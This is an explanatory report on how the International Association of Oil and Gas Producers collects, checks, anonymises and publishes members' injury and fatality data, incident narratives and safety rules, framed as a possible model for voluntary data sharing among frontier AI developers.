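# IOGP's voluntary sharing of oil and gas safety data, and whether frontier AI developers could do the same

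## IOGP and what its members share

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) is a trade association, based in London, of companies that find and produce oil and gas. Every year since 1985, it has collected figures from its members on the people killed and injured in their operations around the world, pooled them, and published the results without showing which company each figure belongs to. IOGP describes the submissions as voluntary and not a condition of membership, and no law requires them. Companies contribute even though they have reasons to keep their accident figures private. They bid against one another for drilling rights, and a bad safety record can lose a company contracts, staff and the goodwill of governments.

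Like oil and gas companies, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are rivals. Whether they could share data about their own failures in a similar way depends a good deal on the details of the oil and gas arrangement, starting with who takes part and what they share.

### The association and its members

Oil companies founded IOGP in London in August 1974, according to the Union of International Associations (UIA). They called it the E&P Forum, for exploration and production, and it took its present name in 1999. Exploration and production, which the industry calls upstream, means looking for oil and gas, drilling for them and getting them out of the ground. IOGP's safety statistics leave out the later stages of refining and selling.

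IOGP has more than 90 members, which meet over 40% of the world's demand for oil and gas. Full members are operators, the companies that run oil and gas fields, and can be private, public or state-owned, according to IOGP's *join us* page. Service companies can join as associates, and industry associations have their own category. IOGP's *Our Members*, a list from June 2021, included the state-controlled companies Saudi Aramco, Petrobras of Brazil and PETRONAS of Malaysia, as well as ExxonMobil and Shell, which private investors own. No single government has authority over all of these companies, so it is hard to see how any one country's law could have produced a worldwide safety count.

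IOGP also represents the industry before regulators, and its European office handles advocacy to the European Union. It therefore has an interest in how the safety figures it publishes look. That is a reason to ask how IOGP compiles the figures, though it is not evidence that they are wrong.

IOGP's earliest committees dealt with weather forecasting and offshore structures rather than safety, its chief executive, Graham Henley, told Energy Voice, an industry news site. These were common problems for companies moving into the northern North Sea. A 1975 British Medical Association report put the risk of death for North Sea oil workers at ten times that of coal miners. Henley also recalled members deciding "very early on" that they did not compete in safety. However, he was speaking as head of the association on its fiftieth anniversary, and ten years separate the medical report from the first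 safety figures, so his account does not establish why IOGP began collecting safety data when it did.

Nobody seems to have published the reasons for the reporting system when it began. Two explanations from the 1990s come closest. *E and P safety performance monitoring*, an article by staff of two Shell companies in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT), says that safety officers want detail so they can find causes and fix them. Managers want a few simple numbers that are hard to misread and that allow comparison, first within the company and then with a region or a whole country. The E&P Forum's reporting system provided figures for such comparisons. A conference paper, *Accident data for the upstream oil & gas industry* (1996), also named comparison between companies as a main use of the data, along with the industry's reputation with regulators and other interested outsiders. Both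 describe how the data were useful once the system existed, so they are weaker evidence of motive than the minutes of a founding meeting would be.

IOGP now dates the start of international data gathering to 1985, but the E&P Forum's *E&P industry safety performance accident data 1997* (1998) gave 1984. One date may refer to the first year covered and the other to the first year of collection, but neither publication explains the difference.

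### Whose injuries the figures cover

Operators rarely do most of the physical work with their own staff. They hire contractors, such as drilling firms, construction companies, caterers, and helicopter and trucking companies. A contributing company (a member that submits data for a given year) typically reports on its contractors' employees as well as its own, so handing dangerous work to a contractor does not remove the accidents from an operator's total.

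Most of the people killed or injured are contractors' employees. IOGP (2026) recorded 52 deaths in 2025, 44 of them among contractors. Contractors also accounted for 713 of the 916 injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

Contractors suffered 44 of the 52 deaths in IOGP's 2025 data, or 85%, mainly because they do most of the work. IOGP publishes a fatal accident rate (FAR), the number of workers killed per 100 million hours worked, so the hours can be calculated from the deaths and the rate. In 2025 the FAR was 1.49 for contractors and 0.89 for company staff, which implies that contractors worked about 2,950 million hours and staff about 900 million. Contractors therefore worked roughly 77% of the hours, and their higher fatality rate accounts for the rest of their share of the deaths.

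The kind of work probably accounts for some of the difference. Contractors had 119 of the 124 injuries with time off in construction and related work and 125 of the 144 in drilling and other well operations, but only 96 of the 150 in production operations, the day-to-day running of a field. The 2025 gap in death rates deserves some caution because the company rate is based on only eight deaths. In 2023, when six company employees and 21 contractors died, the two rates were much closer, at 0.68 and 0.87. The total recordable injury rate (TRIR) covers deaths and every injury that leads to time off, restricted duties or medical treatment, so it is based on more cases and is steadier. In 2025 it was 0.80 per million hours for contractors and 0.58 for company staff.

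### What companies hand over

The annual statistics came first, and IOGP has added other series over time. Several of the dates below come from an overview of its data (IOGP, 2019), and the rest come from its pages on each series.

| Series | Collected since | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Annual safety statistics | 1985 | Deaths, injuries, days lost and hours worked |
| Fatal incident narratives | 1991 | Short accounts of incidents in which someone died |
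| High potential event narratives | 2000 | Short accounts of incidents and near misses that could realistically have killed someone |
| Motor vehicle data | 2000 (deaths), 2008 (crashes) | Deaths on the road, then crashes of all kinds |
| Environmental data | 2001 | Emissions, flaring, spills, water and energy use |
| Causal factors | 2010 | Standard labels for why a fatal incident or high potential event happened |
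| Process safety events | 2010 (pilot), 2011 (annual report) | Unplanned releases of oil, gas or other hazardous material |
| Aviation accidents | 2013 | Accidents and deaths, with flights and hours flown |
| Well control incidents | by 2019 | Lessons from cases in which a crew lost control of the pressure in a well |

For the first six years, members shared only numbers. They then added narratives describing what happened. IOGP classifies each fatal incident by country, cause, activity under way and location (onshore or offshore), and records the victim's age, occupation and type of employer. More recently, the narratives have also covered deaths of third parties, people who work for neither the operator nor its contractors. The main statistics exclude these deaths.

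In IOGP's system, the "cause" of an accident is its type, such as a fall from height or a dropped object, while a "causal factor" is one of the reasons it happened. Before 2010, an analyst could count how many workers across the whole membership had died in falls, but would have had to read each narrative to find out why they fell.

The data series on particular hazards fill gaps in the general count. IOGP notes in its vehicle crash data that driving has historically been the largest single cause of death in members' operations. In the E&P Forum's figures for 1997, vehicle accidents accounted for a third of all deaths. A large gas leak that injures nobody doesn't appear in the injury statistics, even though it could have destroyed the platform if it had caught fire. Members therefore report such releases separately as process safety events, in two classes of severity, with Tier 1 the more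 serious.

Chris Hawkes, then IOGP's safety director, argued in *Eliminating fatalities from the upstream oil and gas industry* (2019) that a shared database makes it possible to see trends in deaths and major process safety events that are too rare at any one company to analyse. For example, at the 2023 rate of 0.82 deaths per 100 million hours worked, a company with somewhat over 20,000 people, working 50 million hours a year, would expect about one death every two and a half years. It could hardly tell from its own record whether its cranes or its trucks were the greater danger. The combined record for 2017 covered 2,999 million hours in 104 countries.

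The newest series covers injuries that cause permanent impairment. An IOGP expert group began work on a common definition in 2022, and in 2025 the association published its first report, covering data for 2022 and 2023. In 2026 it is also asking members about incidents that could have caused a death or permanent impairment in slightly different circumstances, according to *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, a letter from its current safety director (Frost, 2026).

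Much of this is open to anyone. IOGP's data website is free, and visitors can search and sort the figures, download individual charts and tables, and read the narratives. The annual reports are also free, but readers must give a name and an email address. Members who log in get the causal factors and the data behind the charts in editable form. The annual report lists the contributing companies by name but gives their individual results only under company codes, so outsiders cannot see how a particular company did.

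### Statistics, narratives, alerts and legal reports

One accident can produce several kinds of record that are easily confused. Suppose a pipe slips from a crane on an offshore platform and kills a rigger who works for a contractor.

For the statistics, the operator reports this as one death and one fatal incident, under both dropped objects and lifting work. IOGP combines the report with those of other members and publishes the totals the following year. It published the 2025 results on 18 June 2026, so a death in January 2025 would have taken nearly a year and a half to appear. The totals help to show whether deaths from dropped objects are becoming more common, but a crane crew can't use them to find out what went wrong.

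For that, the crew would need the incident narrative, the operator's short account of what happened and why. IOGP publishes these accounts as supplements to the statistics, and its *Safety performance indicators* series labels them as submitted by the companies. They give the operator's version of events rather than an outside investigator's finding.

A safety alert gives some of the same information much sooner, while other crews may still be using the same type of crane. It is meant as a warning, so the sender may issue it before anyone has a full explanation. IOGP used to circulate alerts itself. According to its *Safety Zone* page, it now asks members to send them to Toolbox, a free platform developed by the Energy Institute, another industry body.

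National law would normally also require the operator to report the rigger's death, under its own name, to a government authority, which may have powers to inspect the platform or punish the company. IOGP has no part in these reports, and a company owes them even if it gives IOGP nothing. Governments already receive much of the raw information, each for its own territory, so what IOGP's members do voluntarily is pool it across companies and borders.

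IOGP's members also share events that no authority asks them to report. If a falling pipe narrowly misses a worker and hurts nobody, it does not appear in death statistics. It may not appear in a regulator's incident data either. The Minerals Management Service, then the US offshore regulator, counted blowouts, collisions, explosions, fires, deaths, injuries, pipeline releases and spills of more than 50 barrels in its compilation of offshore incidents for 1995 and 1996. The falling pipe fits none of these categories. JPT's article *Risk management* describes this as a general weakness offshore, because regulators and industry associations typically gather data only on incidents that companies must report to an agency. IOGP's high potential event narratives are a partial exception, since a member can submit a near miss and crews elsewhere can read about it. But IOGP describes the published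 events as selected for their learning value, so their number cannot show how often such near misses happen.

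## How a company's injury records become anonymous published rates

IOGP asks contributing companies to report every death and injury that fits its definitions, though it receives only a selection of near misses. Companies also report the hours their people worked, and IOGP calculates rates from the deaths, injuries and hours. For the 2025 data, the reporting guide came out on 5 February 2026 and the results on 18 June, about four and a half months later.

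Skerry Oil, a company invented for this example, runs offshore platforms and onshore wells in two countries. In one year its own staff worked 6 million hours and its contractors' employees worked 14 million. A pipe slipped from a crane and killed a contractor's rigger, and 17 other people had injuries that needed more than first aid.

### The guide and its forms

Each round starts with a guide to the definitions and forms. The latest, IOGP's *Safety data reporting user guide* (2026), is 78 pages long, and anyone can download it. Companies then enter their figures directly into IOGP's database.

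IOGP publishes the guide after the year it covers has ended, so during the year companies have to record injuries using the definitions they already know. This works as long as the definitions change little, which is usually the case. But in 2018 IOGP added "dropped objects" as a cause of accidents, having previously counted at least some such accidents under "caught in, under or between". Anyone comparing causes from before 2018 with later ones has to allow for this change.

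IOGP's *Safety data reporting user guide* (2020), which covered the 2019 data, contains the reporting forms. A company completes a separate set for each country. On the main form, it enters the number of deaths and of three classes of injury. Two more forms break down the injuries that kept people off work, by cause and by what the person was doing. The company also fills in a separate form with the details of each fatal incident. Other forms cover high potential events, vehicle crashes, process safety events and well control incidents.

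Skerry therefore fills in two sets of figures. Within each, it separates its own staff from contractors' employees, and onshore work from offshore. It can also divide the figures among exploration, drilling, production and construction. Figures for office staff whose work belongs to none of these go under "unspecified", as do all figures from a company that doesn't make the split.

### Which injuries and hours count

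IOGP's definitions sort Skerry's 18 cases by their consequences.

| Class | What puts a case in it | Skerry's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Someone dies as a result of a work-related incident | 1 |
| Lost work day case | The person is unfit for any work on at least one later day, even a rest day | 5 |
| Restricted work day case | The person can work, but not do the whole of the normal job | 4 |
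| Medical treatment case | The injury needs more than first aid but is less serious than the classes above | 8 |

An injury counts as work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or made an older injury significantly worse. IOGP presumes that injuries at work are work-related, with a list of exceptions. Choking on a sandwich does not count, but food poisoning from a meal the employer supplied does. An injury on the journey to work counts only if the company requires people to use its transport. If a worker dies in January from burns suffered in a December fire, IOGP counts the death in the year of the fire.

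An oil company buys from thousands of firms and has little say over how most of them work. Under IOGP's rules, whether the company reports a contractor's injuries depends on the contract. Skerry reports injuries among contractor crews that work under Skerry's safety management system. It also reports injuries at contractors, such as drilling firms, that run their own systems but connect them to Skerry's and report accidents to Skerry. It doesn't report for suppliers with neither arrangement, such as vehicle manufacturers, airlines and hotels. A construction firm building for several customers at its own yard would typically be left out too, so the statistics can miss part of the work of building a platform.

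Many fields have several owners. To avoid counting an injury twice, the company that operates the field reports for the whole field, and the other owners leave it out of their reports. If the operator is not an IOGP member, the owners that are members have to agree on which one will report.

Companies need to count hours as carefully as injuries, since every rate is a number of cases divided by hours. Onshore, they use the hours people worked, including overtime, usually about 2,000 a year per person. Offshore, they count 12 hours for each working day, which gives between 1,600 and 2,300 a year depending on the shift pattern. Holidays don't count. If Skerry overestimated its hours by 10%, all of its rates would be about 9% too low, even if it recorded every injury correctly.

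### Who checks the figures

Skerry checks its own data first. It has to complete a self-assessment questionnaire on how well its figures match what IOGP asked for, and it gets a checklist to make sure no form is missing.

IOGP's database also has built-in checks. IOGP's annual report does not list them, but the guide contains several rules that software could easily test. Each death on the main form should have a matching form that describes the incident. If a company reports five lost work day cases and gives the days lost, the total must be at least five, and no single case can account for more than 180 days.

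IOGP's secretariat, its permanent staff, then reviews each submission and knows which company sent it. The Safety Committee, or one of the specialist groups under it, also reviews the data but sees a code in place of the company's name. Committee members come from member companies, so without the code they would know which accident figures were their rivals'. If a number looks wrong to a committee member, the secretariat asks the company about it.

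If a figure looks wrong and the company cannot confirm it, the secretariat may leave it out of the published data. This keeps obvious mistakes out of the totals, but it also means the published data can be less complete than what companies submitted.

These checks are good at finding figures that contradict each other or look out of line, but much worse at finding an injury that is missing from the figures. Suppose a supervisor on one of Skerry's platforms records a medical treatment case as first aid. First aid cases do not count, so the injury is left out of the statistics, and Skerry's forms still agree with one another. The people best placed to notice the misclassification work for Skerry or its contractors.

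IOGP describes its procedure without mentioning site visits or checks against medical or payroll records, so nobody outside the company routinely looks for under-reporting. IOGP also states that neither it nor its members guarantee the report's accuracy. Deaths are less likely than minor injuries to go unreported, partly because national authorities normally learn of them separately.

Mistakes can also get into the report after the data have passed the checks. In its report on 2020, IOGP gives the number of companies with more than 50 million hours as 47 in one part and 14 in two others. Its table of hours shows that 14 is right.

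### From counts to rates

IOGP calculates four main rates. Besides the FAR and the TRIR, it publishes a fatal incident rate (FIR) and a lost time injury rate (LTIR):

- FAR = deaths × 100 million ÷ hours worked
- FIR = incidents with at least one death × 100 million ÷ hours worked
- LTIR = (deaths + lost work day cases) × 1 million ÷ hours worked
- TRIR = (deaths + lost work day cases + restricted work day cases + medical treatment cases) × 1 million ÷ hours worked

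According to JPT (2025), members reported 32 deaths in 4,159 million hours of work in 2024, a FAR of 0.77 deaths per 100 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, that is about one death a year for every 65,000 workers.

There were also 946 lost work day cases in 2024. Adding the 32 deaths makes 978 cases in 4,159 million hours, which is an LTIR of 0.24.

The FIR counts fatal incidents rather than deaths. A helicopter crash that kills ten workers adds ten to the numerator of the FAR and one to that of the FIR. The FIR can therefore never be higher than the FAR, and the gap between them grows when single incidents kill several people. The 32 deaths in 2024 happened in 21 incidents, which gives an FIR of 0.50. Explosions, fires and burns killed 13 people in five incidents.

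A comparison with 2019 shows why it helps to have both rates. That year IOGP recorded 25 deaths in 22 incidents, for a FAR of 0.82 and an FIR of 0.72. By 2024 the FIR had fallen by 30%, so fatal incidents were rarer for the hours worked. The FAR had fallen by only 6%, because the average fatal incident killed about 1.5 people instead of 1.1. The FIR does not reflect that increase, and the FAR alone would not have shown that fatal incidents had become rarer.

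Some companies do not report medical treatment cases, so including their hours would make the average TRIR too low. IOGP therefore excludes both the injuries and the hours in those submissions from the calculation. In the Asia and Australasia region in 2020, members reported 231 deaths and other recordable injuries in 532 million hours, which would give a TRIR of 0.43. IOGP published 0.48 because it counted only the 91% of hours that came with information on medical treatment.

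Over 20 million work hours, Skerry had a FAR and an FIR of 5.00, an LTIR of 0.30 and a TRIR of 0.90.

### How a company finds its place

IOGP publishes the pooled results by region, country and type of work, and then each company's results under a code. The codes for 2020 ran from A to UU and covered 47 of the 48 contributing companies. IOGP left out the other company because it had not reported on its contractors.

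IOGP assigns the codes in order of LTIR, from highest to lowest. In 2020, company A had the highest rate, at 6.65, and the last seven codes went to companies with no lost time injuries. IOGP reassigns the codes each year, so company F one year may be company T the next.

With an LTIR of 0.30, Skerry would have been company S in 2020, because 18 companies had higher rates. Its managers could recognise their row by its figures and compare it with the averages.

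| Rate | Skerry | All contributing companies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | 5.00 | 0.55 |
| LTIR | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| LTIR, own staff | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| LTIR, contractors | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| TRIR | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TRIR, drilling | 3.00 | 1.47 |
| TRIR, production | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The FAR would have been the highest of any company that year, but it is based on one death. A company of Skerry's size with average risk would have about a one in ten chance of at least one death in a year, and any death would give it a FAR of at least 5.00. IOGP allows for this by leaving companies with less than 50 million hours out of its chart of fatal accident rates, although their figures remain in the data tables.

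The injury rates are more useful. Skerry's were higher than the overall average but lower than the average for other companies with fewer than 50 million hours, which was 0.38 for LTIR and 1.22 for TRIR. Skerry's own staff had slightly lower rates than average, so its contractors pushed its rates above the overall average.

Skerry's production work was safer than average, but its drilling crews had nine recordable injuries in 3 million hours, compared with the four or five expected at the average rate. At that rate, nine or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. This gives the company good reason to look at how its drilling contractors work, though it does not yet prove that they are less safe than others.

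Skerry's own records would have shown its nine drilling injuries, but not that other companies typically had half as many for the same hours. From the coded results, Skerry can see that some companies drill with far fewer injuries. The results don't identify those companies or explain what they do differently, so Skerry doesn't know whom to ask.

### What the codes hide, and what they don't

The codes separate companies' names from their results, but IOGP still publishes other information under each name. Its report on 2020 lists the work hours reported by each of the 48 contributing companies, from 693,000 for Cairn Energy to 277 million for ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, and shows which kinds of data each company supplied. For example, it lists 122 million hours for BP but doesn't show how many people were hurt during those hours.

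Changing the codes every year protects companies further, because nobody can use a code to track a company from one report to the next.

However, readers can often identify a coded company that had deaths, because deaths are whole numbers and IOGP lists companies' hours beside their names. Ten of the coded companies had deaths in 2020, and one of them had a FAR of 4.43. Two deaths in 45.1 million hours give that rate, and only one named contributor's hours fit. The same calculation leaves one candidate for eight of the ten codes and two candidates for each of the others. The deaths it implies add up to 13 or 14, and IOGP reported 14.

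A reader who matches a code to a company can then see that company's injury rates for its staff, its contractors and each type of work. Matching requires only division and two public tables. The anonymity spares companies a published ranking by name, but it would not stop a determined journalist or competitor from identifying them. Matching would be even easier with fewer contributors, which matters for any industry with only a few leading firms.

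The country results have a similar weakness. In a draft of a later report, IOGP (2026) states that it publishes results for a country only if at least two companies reported from it and they reported at least 50,000 hours. If Skerry and one other company were the only contributors in a country, Skerry could subtract its own hours and injuries from the country's figures and get a good estimate of its rival's.

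### What the totals leave out

Some of the gaps come from IOGP's definitions. If one of Skerry's trucks hits and kills a passer-by, the death does not count towards the FAR, but Skerry should still report it to IOGP, which looks for lessons in it internally. The form for fatal incidents covers deaths from injury rather than illness, so a death from cancer after years of chemical exposure would not appear on it. The scope also excludes oil sands mining, as well as refining.

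IOGP states in its draft that it also left out countries and companies under international sanctions, including Russia and Iran, from its data for 2022 and 2023. In 2020, ten companies reported on work in Russia and one on work in Iran. Leaving them out probably has little effect on the worldwide rates, since the Russian hours made up less than 1% of the total in 2020 and the Iranian hours came to only 7,000.

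Companies can choose not to contribute, and in 2020 ten of IOGP's 58 member operating companies submitted nothing. The report doesn't show whether their records were better or worse than those of the 48 that did contribute. The worldwide figures also depend heavily on a few large contributors. Fifteen companies supplied 85% of the hours worked, and the largest supplied 11%. If one of these companies stopped contributing, or another of similar size started, the overall rates could change even if no workplace became safer or more dangerous.

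Contributing companies can also decide how much to submit. All of them report deaths and lost work day cases, but in 2020 IOGP had the number of days lost for only 71% of the hours worked, and the number of days of restricted work for 46%. The newer figures on permanent impairment are also incomplete. For 2024, they cover 3.4 billion hours of work reported by 51 companies, about four-fifths of the hours in IOGP's main statistics for that year.

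## Incident accounts and safety alerts

Skerry Oil, the invented company, can see from IOGP's rates that its drilling crews are injured about twice as often as average, but not why. The rate would be the same whether nine injuries all came from one badly designed pipe rack or from nine unrelated mistakes. To fix the problem, its managers need to know how the accidents happened.

Incident accounts describe how people died, which a count of deaths leaves out. HSE Review's *Explosion fire or burns leading cause of oil gas fatalities* (2025), a trade press article, summarises IOGP's published accounts of two deaths in the United States in 2024. In one, a crew was putting tubing back into a well after a repair when the travelling block, the heavy pulley assembly that hangs in a drilling rig, came down on a worker. The crew had not followed the correct procedures, and someone had disabled or removed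 guards or warning devices. In the other, a telehandler (a forklift with an extending arm) touched an overhead power line and electrocuted a worker. Each death added one to the onshore total, but the accounts also give reasons to check the guards on rigs and where vehicles work near power lines.

### What an account contains

A fatal incident narrative includes the company's own text and labels for the place, accident, work under way and victim, so readers can search for cases like their own. IOGP also sorts high potential events by place, cause and activity.

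The deadliest of the North American incidents in HSE Review's article was a fire at an offshore processing centre in Mexico in 2024. Gas escaped suddenly from a high-pressure heater, caught fire and exploded, killing three contractors. The fire spread because the platform had hazardous chemicals stored on its second and third levels and the emergency response was badly coordinated. The causal factors were lack of planning, failure in communications, and inadequate maintenance, inspection or testing.

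A manager on another platform could act on this account without knowing whose platform it was. It separates what started the fire from what made it worse, so the manager could check at least the condition of the gas heaters and what the platform stores on the decks around them.

Not every account is this useful. When IOGP analysts reviewed ten years of fatal incidents to revise a set of safety rules, they had to drop 38 of the 412 they wanted to use because the companies had written too little for anyone to judge whether a given rule applied. The accounts are also short. IOGP covered the 40 fatal incidents of 2025 in a 28-page document, so each gets well under a page on average.

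The accounts rarely describe a new danger. Frost, who read all the accounts for 2025, wrote that similar incidents had happened before in every case. The most common causes were being struck or caught by something, fires and explosions, and falls from height. Experienced safety managers benefit from the accounts mostly by seeing how a familiar precaution failed at a site much like their own.

### Why the accounts are less anonymous than the rates

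IOGP leaves the company's name out of the narratives, but readers can still identify the company from the details. IOGP's old search page let anyone filter fatal incidents by year, country, activity, cause and type of employer. A reader knows the year of the Mexican fire and that it happened offshore, began with a gas leak and killed three contractors. A fire like that normally makes the news, and news reports normally name the operator. The reader can match the account to those reports without an exact date, because few fires in one country in one year will fit the details.

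Once readers have the name, they can also use the company's deaths and published hours to find its row in the coded results.

Accidents that attract less attention are harder to trace to a company. If one contractor dies in a road crash, a local paper may report it in a few lines without naming the oil company. If a pipe falls and misses everyone, there is probably no news report, and only people who were there, or who heard about it from them, are likely to recognise the account. Anonymity therefore works best for near misses and worst for large fatal accidents, which outsiders already know about.

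Sharing can hurt a company even when the accident is well known. The public may know that there was a fire, but not that the company itself blamed it partly on poor maintenance, a finding that a lawyer for the victims' families would probably want to read.

### IOGP's alert service and its end

IOGP used to run an alert service for warnings too urgent to wait for the annual accounts. It invited oil and gas companies, regulators and suppliers to take part, so a crane manufacturer could report a faulty part without being a member. The sender filled in a Word form in as much detail as possible and emailed it to IOGP with any pictures. IOGP kept the alerts in a searchable database and emailed new ones to people registered on its Safety Zone website.

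IOGP has since taken the Safety Zone offline and stopped circulating alerts, and it now directs members to the Energy Institute's Toolbox instead.

IOGP's notice of the change is undated. The Safety Zone was still online in some form in late 2024 or later, because one of its pages referred readers to the data website for well control lessons from November 2024 onwards. That page does not show when the alerts stopped.

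The notice doesn't give a reason either. The closest thing to one is in IOGP's *Partnership with the Energy Institute will further improve learning*, where Steve Norton, then its safety director, explained why IOGP had started putting its incident lessons on Toolbox. IOGP wanted frontline workers to be able to read them on their phones. Building its own mobile tool could have taken years and cost a lot, so it worked with the Energy Institute instead. A separate IOGP service may have seemed unnecessary once the same material was on Toolbox, but Norton didn't say so.

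The change may have narrowed the range of contributors. In its notice, IOGP invites member companies to send alerts to Toolbox but does not mention regulators or suppliers. Anyone can read what Toolbox publishes.

### How Toolbox selects and edits

The Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, began developing Toolbox with seven large energy companies in 2018. *A Toolbox to help frontline personnel learn from incidents* (King, 2020) describes the problems with ordinary alerts. Office staff often wrote them from investigation reports, with little or no input from the people involved in the incident. Some alerts had too much detail and others too little. Companies emailed them to everyone or pinned them to noticeboards, and so many arrived that workers seldom read them. Many companies also treated sending the alert as the last step and gave crews no time to discuss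 what it meant for their own work.

Toolbox staff accept an item for publication only if it concerns frontline work and could help prevent deaths or serious injuries, which excludes ordinary slips and trips. They then remove anything that identifies the company, which King calls "a key means of overcoming any legal objections". They also take out abbreviations and company jargon, and aim for about 350 words.

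Each written lesson has the same four parts. If Skerry submitted the death of its rigger, the first part would describe how the pipe slipped from the crane and whom it hit. The second would give the immediate causes and underlying ones, such as a poor lifting plan. The third would cover what Skerry learned, and the fourth would list a few open questions for the reader's own crew, such as how the same thing could happen on their site. No part is set aside for the country or date, so a reader would have less to match against the news than in an IOGP narrative.

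A typical user is a supervisor who looks up the day's job before the morning meeting and reads one or two lessons to the crew. Nobody has to log in, which helps contractors, who often can't get into an oil company's internal systems. But without logins, the Energy Institute can't tell which companies use the site.

Toolbox can notify users of new items, but it is mainly a library that people search when a job comes up, whereas IOGP's service emailed people new warnings. The editing probably also takes some time and removes some detail. A crew may well prefer 350 plain words, but an engineer with the same model of crane might want the original report and its photographs.

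Toolbox now has more than 500 alerts in ten languages, according to the Energy Institute's *Learning from incidents, accidents and events*. It had about 60 items during a two-month trial in 2019, when 1,880 people in 46 countries used it. Only 110 people answered a survey during the trial. Nearly 90% of them thought Toolbox would improve how they worked, but three-quarters said they were just testing the site. King, who works for the Energy Institute, acknowledges that the trial could not measure any effect on accidents. That would probably take at least a year of comparing similar sites with and without Toolbox.

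### Lessons from well control incidents

IOGP still publishes some lessons itself on its data website, including a series on well control incidents. In the worst well control incidents, oil and gas rush to the surface and catch fire, as they did at Montara, off Australia, in 2009 and at Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. According to IOGP (2021), it brought together more than 100 experts after these accidents, and they called for measures including an industry-wide database of well control incidents.

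IOGP began the work in 2012 and had issued 24 alerts by September 2014 (IOGP, *Well control incidents database submissions a benefit to industry*, 2014). A subcommittee reviewed the reports, and contributors were kept anonymous. Readers then had to log in as members, but anyone can now read the lessons.

The lessons are technical, and other organisations can build on them. In February 2021, IOGP issued one about an incident in which equipment for testing a blowout preventer, the set of valves that can seal a well in an emergency, shot out of the well. The training body IWCF, which follows the lessons as they come out, used this one to write a short explanation linked to its own syllabuses, according to IWCF's *IOGP Well Control Incident Lesson Sharing*. A drilling crew could therefore learn from the incident on a course without visiting IOGP's website.

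IOGP's *Review of Well Control Incidents* (2021) summarises what its analysts found in 172 reports that members submitted through 2019. Only employees of member companies can read the full results.

### From accounts to the Life-Saving Rules

With enough accounts, analysts can look for precautions that would have prevented many of the deaths. The Life-Saving Rules, a short list of things workers should always do in dangerous jobs, came from this kind of analysis. The original 18 rules drew on 1,484 fatal incidents from 1991 to 2010 and 1,173 high potential events from 2000 to 2010. IOGP estimated that following them could have prevented about 70% of the deaths. IOGP (2018) gives both 2010 and February 2012 as the date of the first rules. The later date seems more likely, since the data run to 2010.

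In 2018 IOGP cut the list to nine. Many oil companies had their own rules, so contractors had to learn a new set for each customer even when the work and its dangers were the same. IOGP wanted a list short enough for the whole industry to adopt, and asked companies not to change the wording.

Analysts chose the nine rules by reviewing the 710 deaths that members had reported for 2008 to 2017. They set aside process safety events, air accidents and violence, because the rules cover only what an individual worker can control. They also dropped 38 incidents with too little information, which left 405 deaths. For each death, they judged whether following a rule would have prevented it or made the accident less serious.

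| Rule | One thing it asks of a worker | Deaths it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Line of Fire | Keep clear of moving objects, vehicles and anything that could fall | 135 |
| Driving | Always wear a seat belt | 45 |
| Safe Mechanical Lifting | Never walk under a suspended load | 38 |
| Working at Height | Tie on to an approved anchor point | 33 |
| Energy Isolation | Check that no stored energy is left before starting | 26 |
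| Confined Space | Confirm that someone has tested the air | 21 |
| Bypassing Safety Controls | Get permission before disabling safety equipment | 16 |
| Work Authorisation | Stop and reassess if conditions change | 10 |
| Hot Work | Remove or isolate anything that could burn | 6 |
| None of the nine | | 75 |

The rules covered 330 of the 405 deaths, or 81%. The analysts later found that the rules also applied to 46 deaths in process safety events, bringing the total to 376, or 53% of all 710 deaths.

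These figures are better evidence of how well the rules describe past accidents than of how many lives they will save. The analysts chose the rules to fit these same deaths, so we should expect a high percentage. The estimate also assumes that everyone would follow every rule. The biggest contribution comes from the broadest rule, Line of Fire, which covers almost any way of being hit or crushed. IOGP has since divided it into ten types of hazard with more specific questions and actions. The rules do seem to describe the right dangers, because most fatal incidents since 2018 have involved a breach of at least one.

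However, a worker can breach a rule without being careless, for example if the company never installed an anchor point to tie on to. One IOGP member re-examined 353 incidents it had labelled as possible violations by individuals. In 90% of them, it found causes in how the company organised the work, such as unclear procedures, a lack of skills or resources, or misleading labels and alarms. IOGP therefore tells companies to make it possible to follow the rules before they consider punishing anyone for breaking them.

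### The Process Safety Fundamentals

IOGP produced a second list, the ten Process Safety Fundamentals, for gas leaks and explosions, because these often have causes that no single worker controls. It based the list on 56 events that killed 128 people between 2007 and 2017, or about five events a year across the whole membership.

The analysts began with a long list of possible fundamentals, drawn from the accounts and members' experience. JPT's *IOGP Releases Report on Process Safety Fundamentals* explains that they linked each fatal event to one or more of these, then shortlisted those linked to the most events or deaths. The final list includes "We maintain safe isolation", which means keeping equipment securely cut off from sources of pressure and energy while people work on it. Two of the ten, "We respect hazards" and "We report weak signals", were not in the original data analysis. IOGP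 added them later because it came to see them as underlying causes of many of the events.

IOGP's *Process Safety Fundamentals* extends the analysis to 2023, by which time there had been 81 events and 162 deaths. Only 68 of the accounts had enough detail to use, and the analysts linked 64 of those to at least one fundamental.

The other 17 events, most of which lacked a usable account, were deadlier on average. They killed 53 workers, or about three each, compared with 105, or about 1.6 each, for the 64 linked events. One or two very large accidents could explain much of the difference. But companies may also write less about their worst accidents, perhaps because of lawsuits or unfinished investigations. If so, the shared record would have the least information about the accidents other companies most need to learn from.

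IOGP does not require its members to adopt the fundamentals, although an official at Australia's offshore safety regulator has encouraged companies to do so. IOGP also advises against disciplining workers who fail to follow a fundamental, because it wants them to speak up when one is impossible to follow. The company can then change the equipment or the procedure.

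## Why companies contribute without a legal duty

IOGP's analysts could write the Life-Saving Rules and the Process Safety Fundamentals only because members had voluntarily submitted hundreds of accounts of deaths. Some members withhold their accounts each year. Contributing companies have said little publicly about their reasons, so any explanation has to rest mostly on which companies take part, what they gain from it and how companies in other dangerous industries have behaved.

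### Who contributes and who doesn't

HSE Now, a news service for the upstream industry, reported in *Safety Performance in 2017* (2018) that 45 companies contributed safety data for 2017. In the next year's report, *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents*, it put the number at 46. IOGP counted 58 for 2023. At least 51 probably contributed for 2024, because that many supplied data for IOGP's separate report on deaths and permanent impairment.

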